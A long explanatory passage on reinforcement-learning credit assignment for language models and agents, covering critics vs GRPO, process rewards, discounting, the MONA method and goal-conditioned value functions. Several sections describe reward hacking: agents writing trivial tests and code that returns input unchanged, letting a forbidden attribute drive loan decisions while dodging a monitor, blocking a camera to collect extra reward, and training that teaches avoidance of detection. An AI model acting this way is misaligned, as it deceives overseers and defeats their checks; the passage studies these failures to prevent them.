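If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a lucky mistake or a pointless digression in a correct answer as strongly as the step that solved the problem, and it discourages the good steps in a wrong answer along with the bad ones. These errors tend to average out over many samples, but a habit that often appears in correct answers can be reinforced even if it doesn't help produce them.

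Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which prompts most affect training. When seven of eight answers are correct, the single failure gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure when half are correct. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division. In either version, the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, such as when every attempt at a task fails.

### Whether a critic is worth its cost

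Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation starts from the direction in which a batch of experience pushes the model. A batch of B attempts matches the ideal direction to a degree of approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 is a perfect match. The number c is the best match the method can reach with unlimited data, and ν measures its noise. A critic lowers the noise, but relying on its estimates can also lower c, which more data cannot repair.

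Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 attempts per batch, PPO scores 0.50 and GRPO scores 0.25. With 4,096, PPO scores 0.79 and GRPO scores 0.90. They score the same with 1,500 attempts per batch.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Once batches reached 1,024 answers on mathematics problems, GRPO did better than a PPO variant that relied heavily on its critic. PPO variants that relied on the critic less never fell behind GRPO, but their lead disappeared at 256 or 1,024 answers. For agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO led until the methods tied at the largest batch tested, 2,048 attempts. In the longest version of a simulated running task, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at a batch size of 65,536.

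A critic therefore helps mainly when collecting many attempts is impractical. Once GRPO matches the results of training with a critic, it needs less computing power to achieve them. The terminal comparison is the closest to current agents but the weakest evidence, because Wei and colleagues trained only once per setting. Their critics also received information hidden from the model, so the results may overstate how well ordinary critics would work.

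### Critics with extra information

A critic is used only in training, so it can receive information the model will not have later, such as the reference answer. Having the answer makes a partial solution much easier to judge. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the extra information does not bias training if, given the text so far, it is independent of the token the model chooses next.

A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the model writes anything, but the final score of the attempt being evaluated does not. A critic that received that score could predict the reward perfectly, so every advantage would be zero at λ = 1 and the model would learn nothing.

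They tested this with a model of 4 billion parameters in four settings, using λ = 1 so that the critic could affect training only by reducing noise. Training with the informed critic led to more reward than training with an ordinary critic in all four settings, and more than using the group average in the three settings that included that comparison. The largest gain over an ordinary critic came in Sudoku, where the informed critic had access to the completed grid. In a task about predicting what programs do, the informed critic's only extra information was the other answers in the group and their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average on that task, but the informed critic did better than both.

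These scores are rewards during training, averaged over two or three runs, and the methods with critics used more computing power. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) provides evidence from larger models. Its critic can also receive a reference answer or a grading rubric, and its predictions are limited to the range of possible rewards. On mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or exceeded a group-based method while sampling only one answer per prompt.

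Another option is to rely on the critic only to the extent that it has proved reliable. Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER method mixes the group average with the critic's estimate in the proportion that best predicted rewards in earlier batches. It did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, although the group average alone did best on Sudoku. *EVPO* (2026) instead drops the critic entirely whenever the critic adds more noise than it removes.

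The score from a good critic can still be a poor reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training a model with a frozen critic's score as the only reward. The score depended partly on answer length, so the model could raise it by writing longer or shorter answers. The remedy was to correct the score for length and then convert it to pass or fail.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A model cannot learn from a reward given only at the end of a task if it never earns that reward. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models to produce a film quotation by rewarding only the complete phrase. Models first trained towards the phrase learned quickly, while those first trained away from it never produced it and never improved. Clay and colleagues report that partial rewards can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows at first, if the rewards are accurate.

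One source of such rewards is a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up these scores encourages reward hacking. The table shows a wrong solution to a geometry problem, taken from their training. The first three steps consist of thinking about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it.

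| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Credit in the minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training reinforces the thinking steps and discourages all the attempts at a solution. The model learns to think without ever answering.

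Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get 0. In this example, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 and the last two would get 0. In practice they use a smoother version, which gives lower scores more weight and then sums the weighted scores as usual. The last column shows the result, in which every step loses credit and the first error loses the most.

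They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Training with the sum collapsed at the beginning, while training with the minimum took 30% as many steps to reach about the same performance as training on checked final answers. Adding checked answers for 10% of the problems gave the best result, a 53.3% average over five benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Taking the minimum reduced reward hacking but did not end it. Cheng and colleagues observed models that thought without solving, wrote a single step, or wrote no steps. Taking the minimum may encourage very short answers, since an extra step can lower the worst score but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues countered the single-step answers by changing the baseline. Models could also exploit rewards for checked answers, because the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers as correct, and training on these collapsed within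 five updates.

Summing step rewards fails here because each plausible step adds reward that is never subtracted later, like the bonus for entering cell 1 in the corridor. Rewards for changes in progress can be summed without rewarding padding.

### Measuring progress with the task's own checks

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress during a task. Each task comes with checks that decide success at the end, and *ProCredit* also runs them after every turn during training. Progress Φ is the fraction of checks passed, and the reward for each turn is half the change in Φ.

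In the paper's example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and switch off two others, so there are three checks. One attempt reads the list of alarms and stops. Another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off one of the others, then stops. Both fail, so a reward based only on success gives both 0. ProCredit gives the second attempt 0.167 for each check passed, or 0.333 in total. A complete success gets 1.5. If a later turn undid one of the changes, the agent would lose the 0.167 for that check.

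The method uses these rewards twice. It compares the total scores of whole attempts, as GRPO does, and adds a second advantage for each turn based on the total reward from that turn onward. The credit for a turn therefore exceeds the credit for the next one by the progress the turn made. Reading the list gets the same credit as the change that follows it. In the second attempt, declaring the task complete too early gets the lowest credit.

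This resembles potential-based shaping, but Ma and colleagues leave the potential in place at the end because setting it to zero would remove the difference between the two failed attempts. They prove that any success still scores higher than any failure, and that the best policies stay the same if some policy can always complete the task.

If no policy can always succeed, the reward may favour partial work. An approach that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise passes no checks earns an average reward of 0.15. One that never succeeds but always passes two of the three checks earns 0.333, so training pushes the model towards it.

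Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several applications. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best method with a final reward only | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
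| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

ProCredit's lead is clear for the smallest model and very small for the largest. On a harder set of 417 tasks, it led the best method with only a final reward by 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points across the three model sizes. It also beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points at all three sizes in a second environment, though that test had only 21 tasks. Adding final progress to the score did not consistently help, so the benefit seems to come from crediting the turn that made the progress.

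### How discounting penalises length

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 in the turn-level credit reduced the largest model's score by more than 13 points, a much larger effect than the choice of method (last row of the table).

Ma and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If the agent takes an extra turn that leaves the environment unchanged, every later reward arrives one turn later and is discounted by another factor of γ in the returns of earlier turns. Each earlier turn's return therefore loses a fraction 1 − γ of the discounted value of those later rewards, which is 5% per added turn when γ is 0.95 and nothing when γ is 1. They call this loss a length tax, and it applies even if the added turn looks up information the agent needs.

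They then took the runs with γ = 0.95 and examined the groups in which every attempt had succeeded. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recomputed the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this share fell to between 5% and 16%. Only γ changed, so discounting had clearly favoured the short attempts.

Agents trained with discounting took fewer turns and did worse on tasks that needed many. On the hardest tasks, discounting reduced the 9B model's average from 31.2 turns to 24.1 and its completion rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. Its success rate on easy tasks fell less, from 95.2% to 88.6%.

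#### The same pressure on purpose

In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use discounting to encourage shorter runs. Their agent searches the web to answer questions, and each search takes time and money. They argue that a correct answer after 5 well-chosen steps is better than one after 20 unfocused steps. Step t of a T-step run gets a reward of γ^(T−t) if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.

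With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, step 3 receives a credit of 0.995² = 0.990 in a 5-step success and 0.995¹⁷ = 0.918 in a 20-step success. The same step therefore receives about 7.8% more credit in the shorter run. With γ = 0.95, it would receive 116% more.

Even a 7.8% difference can matter a lot after normalisation. As in GRPO, Chen and colleagues subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which they calculate over all the steps in a group. If a group contains only these two runs, step 3 gets an advantage of +1.0 in the short one and −1.5 in the long one, so training discourages a step that led to a correct answer. In a group that also contains failures, the gap between success and failure accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the penalty for length is much weaker.

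Discounting had a mild effect in their experiment. It reduced the average run from 19.13 to 18.04 turns, and average accuracy over six benchmarks went from 48.3% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.0 and 0.4 points on two benchmarks that need extensive browsing, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### When brevity is part of the objective

The pressure toward shorter runs distorts the objective if discounting by γ gives up more success for speed than the designer would. Suppose one approach always succeeds and another takes ten fewer turns but sometimes fails. At the start, the shorter approach has the higher expected discounted reward whenever its chance of success exceeds γ¹⁰, which is 95% for γ = 0.995 but only 60% for γ = 0.95. A designer who pays for every search might accept the first trade, but few would accept the second. In AppWorld, the intended objective was to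 complete the task, with no credit for speed.

A designer who does want brevity can specify it more precisely with a reward based on length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several such rewards on mathematics in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. MATH500 is the easiest of their four benchmarks and AIME is the hardest.

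| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average tokens, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 28.9 | 10,177 |
| Cut off at 8,192 tokens | 81.8 | 24.8 | 2,915 |
| Cut off at 4,096 tokens | 77.7 | 19.2 | 1,646 |
| Reward for being shorter than the group | 78.1 | 28.1 | 3,085 |
| Bonus for correct answers under 4,096 tokens | 83.9 | 31.0 | 3,636 |
| Bonus with a target set by difficulty | 84.2 | 34.2 | 3,520 |

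Cutting answers off treats long correct answers as wrong. This did the most damage on AIME, where over 75% of the original model's answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

Rewarding correct answers for being shorter than others in the group did more harm on the easy problems. A shorter answer is always possible, and Liu and colleagues found that the model exploited this by writing too little. Early in training, its accuracy fell while its reward rose.

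Their own method adds 0.5 to the reward of a correct answer that stays under a target length. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.5, a short answer with a 75% chance of being right has the same expected reward as a long one that is certain to be right. The method can still favor a substantial loss of accuracy to get under the target, but a model already below it gains nothing by writing less.

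The method in the last row sets separate length targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. Each target is the shortest length at which a group of attempts is expected to include at least one correct answer, so hard problems get longer targets.

Practice on mathematics may account for some or all of the accuracy gains in the last two rows. Liu and colleagues compare with the model before this training, and the training also rewarded correct answers, so the gains don't show that brevity improves reasoning. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a variant with adaptive targets cut average length by 38% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

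## Short optimisation horizons with approval as the reward

Discounting by 0.95 per turn made agents skip useful steps. Setting γ to 0 goes much further, because training then no longer reinforces an action for anything it makes possible later. Researchers call this myopic optimisation. (The corrigibility transformation, which a later section explains, also sets γ to 0.)

Myopic optimisation removes the training signal for harmful and useful plans alike. Suppose the corridor has a camera at the exit, and the agent can cover it with an extra action in cell 0. Covering the camera takes one step and gives a reward of 0, but a fault then makes the exit give 12 instead of 10. The designer wants the agent to walk straight out. With γ = 0.9, covering the camera first is worth 0.729 × 12 = 8.75 and walking straight out is worth 8.1, so ordinary training teaches the agent to cover the camera. With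 γ = 0, both first steps are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to cover the camera or to walk towards the exit.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a way to recover useful plans that short-horizon training can lose. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. Training adds this approval to the immediate reward and still optimises one step at a time.

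### The two objectives

In each state, ordinary training favours the action that maximises

reward + γ × expected value of the next state

and MONA favours the action that maximises

reward + approval

The value in the first formula comes from rewards the agent later collects, while the approval in the second comes from the overseer's expectations and must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

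In the corridor, suppose the overseer knows the way to the exit but doesn't know about the fault. Its approval for each action is the discounted value it expects from the next cell. Moving right from cell 0 gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Covering the camera leaves the agent in cell 0, so the overseer considers it a wasted step and gives it 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

| What training uses to judge the first step | Move right | Cover the camera |
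|---|---|---|
| All later rewards, γ = 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.75 |
| Next reward only | 0 | 0 |
| Next reward plus approval | 8.1 | 7.29 |

The overseer steers the agent away from covering the camera as long as it sees no benefit in the action, even if it doesn't recognise the action as a hack.

This kind of approval replaces the agent's own estimate in the target, as the designer's guess did in the side-cell example, so later experience cannot correct it. MONA uses this property so that nothing the agent later collects at the exit can raise the credit for covering the camera.

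Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. They also prove that if the approval comes from the values of some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state. For example, approvals based on the coin-flip policy give a move right from cell 0 a score of 0.9 × 5.24 = 4.72 and a move left 0.9 × 4.29 = 3.86. Moving right also scores higher in the other two cells, so the trained agent walks straight out even though the coin-flip policy wanders. In both results, success is measured by the reward the designer wrote, so they don't show that the reward is right.

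### Single-step and multi-step hacks

The method relies on a distinction between single-step and multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, the policy receives a high reward for one undesired action, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's false belief to please them. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy with a high return, and that return requires at least two of the strategy's steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Covering the camera is part of a multi-step hack because it earns nothing by itself and the exit gives only 10 without it.

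A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. One turn of a dialogue is a natural step, however many words it contains.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails when nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad. Farquhar and colleagues expect long strategies to be the hardest to judge, because early steps can interfere with the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no one has seen before. MONA is meant to leave developers with only single-step hacks, which are often easier to detect.

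The main theorem in the MONA paper compares the agent's control incentives under ordinary training and under MONA. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to something in the training objective. Under ordinary training, an action affects the state, which affects every later state, and each of those affects a reward in the objective, so the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the objective includes only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has a control incentive on those two and on the immediate state, but on nothing later.

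The agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. But a short horizon removes the credit for arranging to receive approval later and for gradually changing people's preferences, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues built two tasks with two steps each and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on both. The ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards, and their training differed only in that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

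#### Writing tests and then code

In the first task, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass those tests. A second model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500, and each method had ten runs with different random seeds.

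During training, the ordinary agents earned high rewards but did badly on high-quality tests that they never saw. After about 500 training steps, they often wrote the same trivial test ten times. On one sorting problem, an agent's tests all used the already sorted list 1 to 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Because of the length penalty, this earned slightly more reward than calling Python's sorting function.

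The MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. They also tried narrow tests during training, but the later reward for easy code never reinforced the step in which they wrote the tests. The rating for validity and correctness served as a crude form of approval for that step, and it was enough even though it ignored coverage.

The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without this instruction, the model was already so good at such problems that training had little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues think the prompt affected what the agents explored, so the experiment is better evidence about the two training objectives than about how often ordinary training would go wrong.

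#### Deciding on loans

The second task was to accept or reject invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the agent's written summary of the application. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

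In five runs per method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor rarely penalised either, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. This greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but left the MONA agents' scores about the same, so ordinary training, unlike MONA, had let the forbidden attribute influence decisions despite the monitor.

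### How behaviour changes with the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox to study optimisation horizons between one step and a full episode, because two-step tasks cannot show what happens at these horizons. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but ends early if a camera detects a box entering the hole. The designer wants one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both.

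Suppose, for illustration, that pushing in one box takes 8 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20 and starts in a different direction. An agent that receives no approval chooses the plan with the highest total reward within its horizon, so the length of the horizon can change which plan it chooses.

| Optimisation horizon | Highest total within it | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
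| 1 to 7 steps | Only step penalties | Fails to solve the task |
| 8 to 19 steps | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | Pushes in one box, as intended |
| 20 steps or more | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | Blocks the camera and pushes in both |

As the horizon grew in the experiments, the agents first failed, then did the intended act, and then hacked the reward. The changes were gradual because the agents started from many different positions. The researchers computed the policies exactly instead of training a network, so randomness in training did not affect the results.

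Adding approval to the reward changes which optimisation horizons lead to the intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues calculated each state's value under a policy that does the task as intended, and used that value as the approval. With exact approval, an agent with a horizon of one step behaved as intended. When they added random noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking, but the designer then has to find a horizon long enough to compensate for the overseer's errors and too short for the agent to learn the hack.

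Agents given no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they were better at avoiding hacking than agents given very noisy approval. Very noisy approval can therefore be worse than none if safety is the only concern.

The safe range of horizons also depends on how long the hack takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The researchers could count the hack's steps in this gridworld, but a designer who doesn't know what the hack is has to choose the horizon cautiously.

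For horizons between the two extremes, the general objective sums the real rewards over a fixed number of steps and then adds approval for what follows. This resembles an n-step target with the overseer's judgement in place of the critic's estimate. Unlike a low γ, it gives near rewards close to full weight and ignores all rewards past the cut-off. However, rewards past one action's cut-off still influence that action indirectly, because they shape the policy's later actions, which affect the rewards used to judge the first one.

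No simple rule relates the length of the horizon to the result. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent with a one-step horizon happens to choose the better path and earns a total of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. A short-sighted agent might likewise start a long hack because the first steps earn reward by themselves, so Farquhar and colleagues cannot prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks.

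#### Training a network on the same task

The DeepMind team repeated the gridworld experiment with neural networks trained by PPO, averaging ten runs per method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data the team released. Ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended act in 7.7%, while MONA agents hacked in none and did the intended act in 99.9%.

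To test whether MONA had worked only because its agents never came across the hack, the DeepMind researchers started training from a policy that always hacked. In all three runs, MONA removed the hacking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters, at least when the approval is exact.

In another test, two language model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to competing, and they also competed under MONA. Because ordinary training did not produce the hack, the test could not show whether MONA would have prevented it.

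### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to predict an action's effects may want to see what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model complete the task after the agent's first step. The reward the copy obtained became the approval for that step. Hacking returned, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions, even though the agent was still optimising only one step at a time.

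The corridor gives the same result. If a frozen agent walks to the exit after each first step and reports its discounted reward as approval, covering the camera gets 8.75 and moving right gets 8.1. The approval now includes the fault that the short horizon was meant to exclude. In the theorem's terms, there is a new path of arrows from the action through later states to the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how strongly they depend on outcomes. In the safest option, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves only actions that would help it do so. This rules out plans that the overseer can understand but could not carry out. Alternatively, the overseer can predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, without observing what the agent does next. They expect this option to be the right choice in many cases, and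 they used it in their main experiments.

Asking a stronger predictor is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid accordingly, leading the overseer to approve the hack unknowingly. Finishing the task in a simulator lets actual consequences influence the approval, and the risk is greatest when the agent itself finishes the task. If the overseer watches the whole episode in the real environment and bases its approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

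#### Learning the approval from examples

The exact approval in the gridworld required a policy that already did the task perfectly. A practical overseer would make mistakes, and Heath, an independent researcher, tested approval that a model learns from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

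| Training in the gridworld | Hacked | Did the intended act | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent usually fails, so it has little opportunity to hack, and it trained for less than a five-hundredth as long as the others. Most settings also had only one run. Heath points out that longer training might have produced either competent agents or renewed hacking. His first two rows come from the released data, not from new training runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

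### What the method costs

An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose steps the overseer can recognise as good in advance, so it can miss better ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Leading players thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, rejecting such a move only weakens play, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, a move that baffles the overseer but earns a high return could be either a good new strategy or a way of exploiting the reward.

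MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it does not optimise the total reward. In the coding task this was an advantage, but without the hidden tests a developer would have seen only the lower reward and judged the agent to be worse.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent could list each test's expected answer in its code and return the right one for each input, without solving the problem. This needs no preparation in the first step, so MONA does not remove the reward for it, though the penalty for long code discourages it. The size of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps. If the agent wrote its tests and its code in a single step, with one reward for both, the hack that MONA prevented would become a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that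 the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable harm on its own.

The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised more monitoring first, because those systems could do limited damage and developers could usually detect hacking and correct the reward. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against such a monitor can teach the agent to avoid detection, as happened in the earlier experiments with learned detectors.

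Hacking has since become common in long coding tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) reports gains on the proxy without real gains in 73.8% of evaluations on Kernel-Bench, where agents optimise low-level code, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The gap between proxy and real performance grew when agents had more steps. These results weaken the case for waiting, though not decisively, because the evaluators could still measure the hacking. They also do not show that a shorter training horizon would have helped, because the number of steps an agent may take on a task is different from the horizon used to train it.

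### Short-sighted training and far-sighted policies

The theorem about control incentives describes what training rewards, not how the trained policy chooses its actions. Richard Ngo made this objection to myopic training in 2020. If an overseer approves actions that are useful in the long run, a network can earn that approval by working out long-run consequences itself, and training will reinforce whatever planning it does.

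Ngo supported the point with a formula. Any approval function M equals the optimal Q values for some ordinary reward, namely

reward = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, ·)

Suppose the approvals in the original corridor are the correct Q values. The formula then gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for the move from cell 0 to cell 1 and 10 for the move into the exit, the same as the designer's original rewards. Perfect approval and the original reward therefore favour the same actions, and a policy that plans a route to the exit does equally well under both.

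The equivalence is less informative when the feedback contains mistakes. Ordinary training carries the faulty reward of 12 at the exit back to the step that covers the camera. A mistaken approval affects only the action it was given for, so a long hack requires the overseer to be wrong at several steps, or at the one step that makes the rest possible.

Ngo doubted that this protection would survive in a capable system. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the predicted book contains propaganda that sways the overseer, the overseer will approve the opening more strongly, and training will reinforce the plan to write that book. An overseer who cannot predict the book in such detail won't be swayed by the propaganda, but may also be unable to reward a good plot. How much this matters depends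 on whether overseers can recognise good steps without forecasting their results in detail, and nobody has tested that on a task of this kind.

Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the objection. They note that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about the policy, and that a model that has acquired its own character might pursue hacks that training never rewarded. But they consider it much less dangerous for an agent to find a long hack by accident than for training to search for one.

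In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode. He argues that this also holds for short episodes if they are designed to produce long-term optimisation. Approval for long-term usefulness could have that effect. Neither experiment could have revealed it, because the gridworld agents computed from tables had no goals beyond the values they were given, and the language models worked on two-step tasks.

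## Policies and value functions that take the goal as an input

The warehouse robot cannot influence which destination a dispatcher gives it next. After each change, its value estimates are still for the old destination. The designer can let the robot relearn these estimates after every change, or train it beforehand on many goals, with the goal as an input.

### How long relearning takes

If a designer changes the reward by at most d on any step, the return of every policy changes by at most d + γd + γ²d + …, which is d/(1 − γ). The best achievable values also change by at most this amount.

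A critic that keeps its old values therefore starts with an error of up to d/(1 − γ). One full sweep updates every stored value and, by the contraction proof, multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The table gives an example with d = 1.

| γ | Largest starting error | Sweeps to cut it a hundredfold | Sweeps to bring it below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 688 |

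These figures are for the worst case. The corridor needed only four passes from a table of zeros, because no cell is more than three moves from the exit. But a learner that updates one entry at a time from noisy samples usually needs far more work than one that uses full sweeps.

If the reward keeps changing, the critic's estimates may never match the values under the current reward. With γ = 0.9 and a reward change of up to 1 every ten sweeps, the upper bound on the critic's error just before each change converges to about 5.4.

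### Old records and new rewards

An agent with a replay buffer has a further problem because the buffer still contains rewards from the old rule. Suppose the designer moves the reward of 10 from cell 3 to cell 0. Entering cell 3 still ends the episode but now gives no reward. A critic that trains on both old and new records of the move from cell 2 to cell 3 learns their average reward. Turning back from cell 2 towards cell 0 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent keeps walking to cell 3 as long as that average stays above 9, even if all its other estimates are correct. With 900 old records of the move in the buffer, the agent has to enter cell 3 more than 100 times under the new rule before the average falls below 9.

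The remedy is to recompute the reward and the end-of-episode flag in every record under the new rule. This is valid because, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the goal influences which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do, so a record of what happened stays true under any goal. The learner must be off-policy because the agent chose the recorded actions while pursuing a different goal.

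Relabelling works only if the records contain the information used by the new reward rule. If the designer starts rewarding delivery of the parcel but the buffer holds only positions, the designer can't recompute the rewards. Even with correct labels, the critic still has to update its values by sweeping through the data, though it can use stored data without sending the robot out again.

### One value function for many goals

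Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed learning a single function V(s, g) that takes a state s and a goal g. If g specifies which cell of the corridor is the exit, an agent in cell 1 has a value of 9 when g is "cell 3" and 10 when g is "cell 0". Changing g changes the value without any update to the network.

The method of Schaul and colleagues turns the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and another function combines these into a value. What the network learns about one goal can help with similar goals, and Schaul and colleagues showed that it could generalise to goals it had not seen in training. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a use in industrial control, where the goal is a setpoint, such as a temperature that an operator wants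 the plant to hold. States and goals are the same kind of quantity in this case, and the survey recommends handling them with symmetric networks.

In the usual training procedure, the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, so V(s, g) is the value of pursuing g to the end. Changing the goal partway through can corrupt a bootstrapped target. Suppose the agent moves from cell 1 to cell 2 on its way to cell 3, and the goal changes to cell 0 as it arrives. Cell 2 is worth 10 under the old goal and 9 under the new one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target that uses the new goal is 8.1 instead of 9, so the update wrongly attributes the drop to the move. Using the old goal on both sides of the update avoids this. A later section describes a baseline that cancels the effect of a goal change.

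#### Learning from failed attempts

Sampling goals at random works only if the agent earns rewards often enough to learn from them, as *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out.

Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with this by relabelling failed attempts. Suppose the agent starts in cell 0 with cell 3 as its goal but runs out of time in cell 2. Their algorithm stores the attempt with its original goal, then stores it again with cell 2 as the goal. In the second copy, the last move earns a reward of 10, so the critic learns something true about how to reach cell 2.

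"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested hindsight relabelling on a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and gets a reward of −1 on every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flips will almost never produce the target. DQN alone solved the task with at most 13 bits, but with hindsight relabelling it easily solved it with 50.

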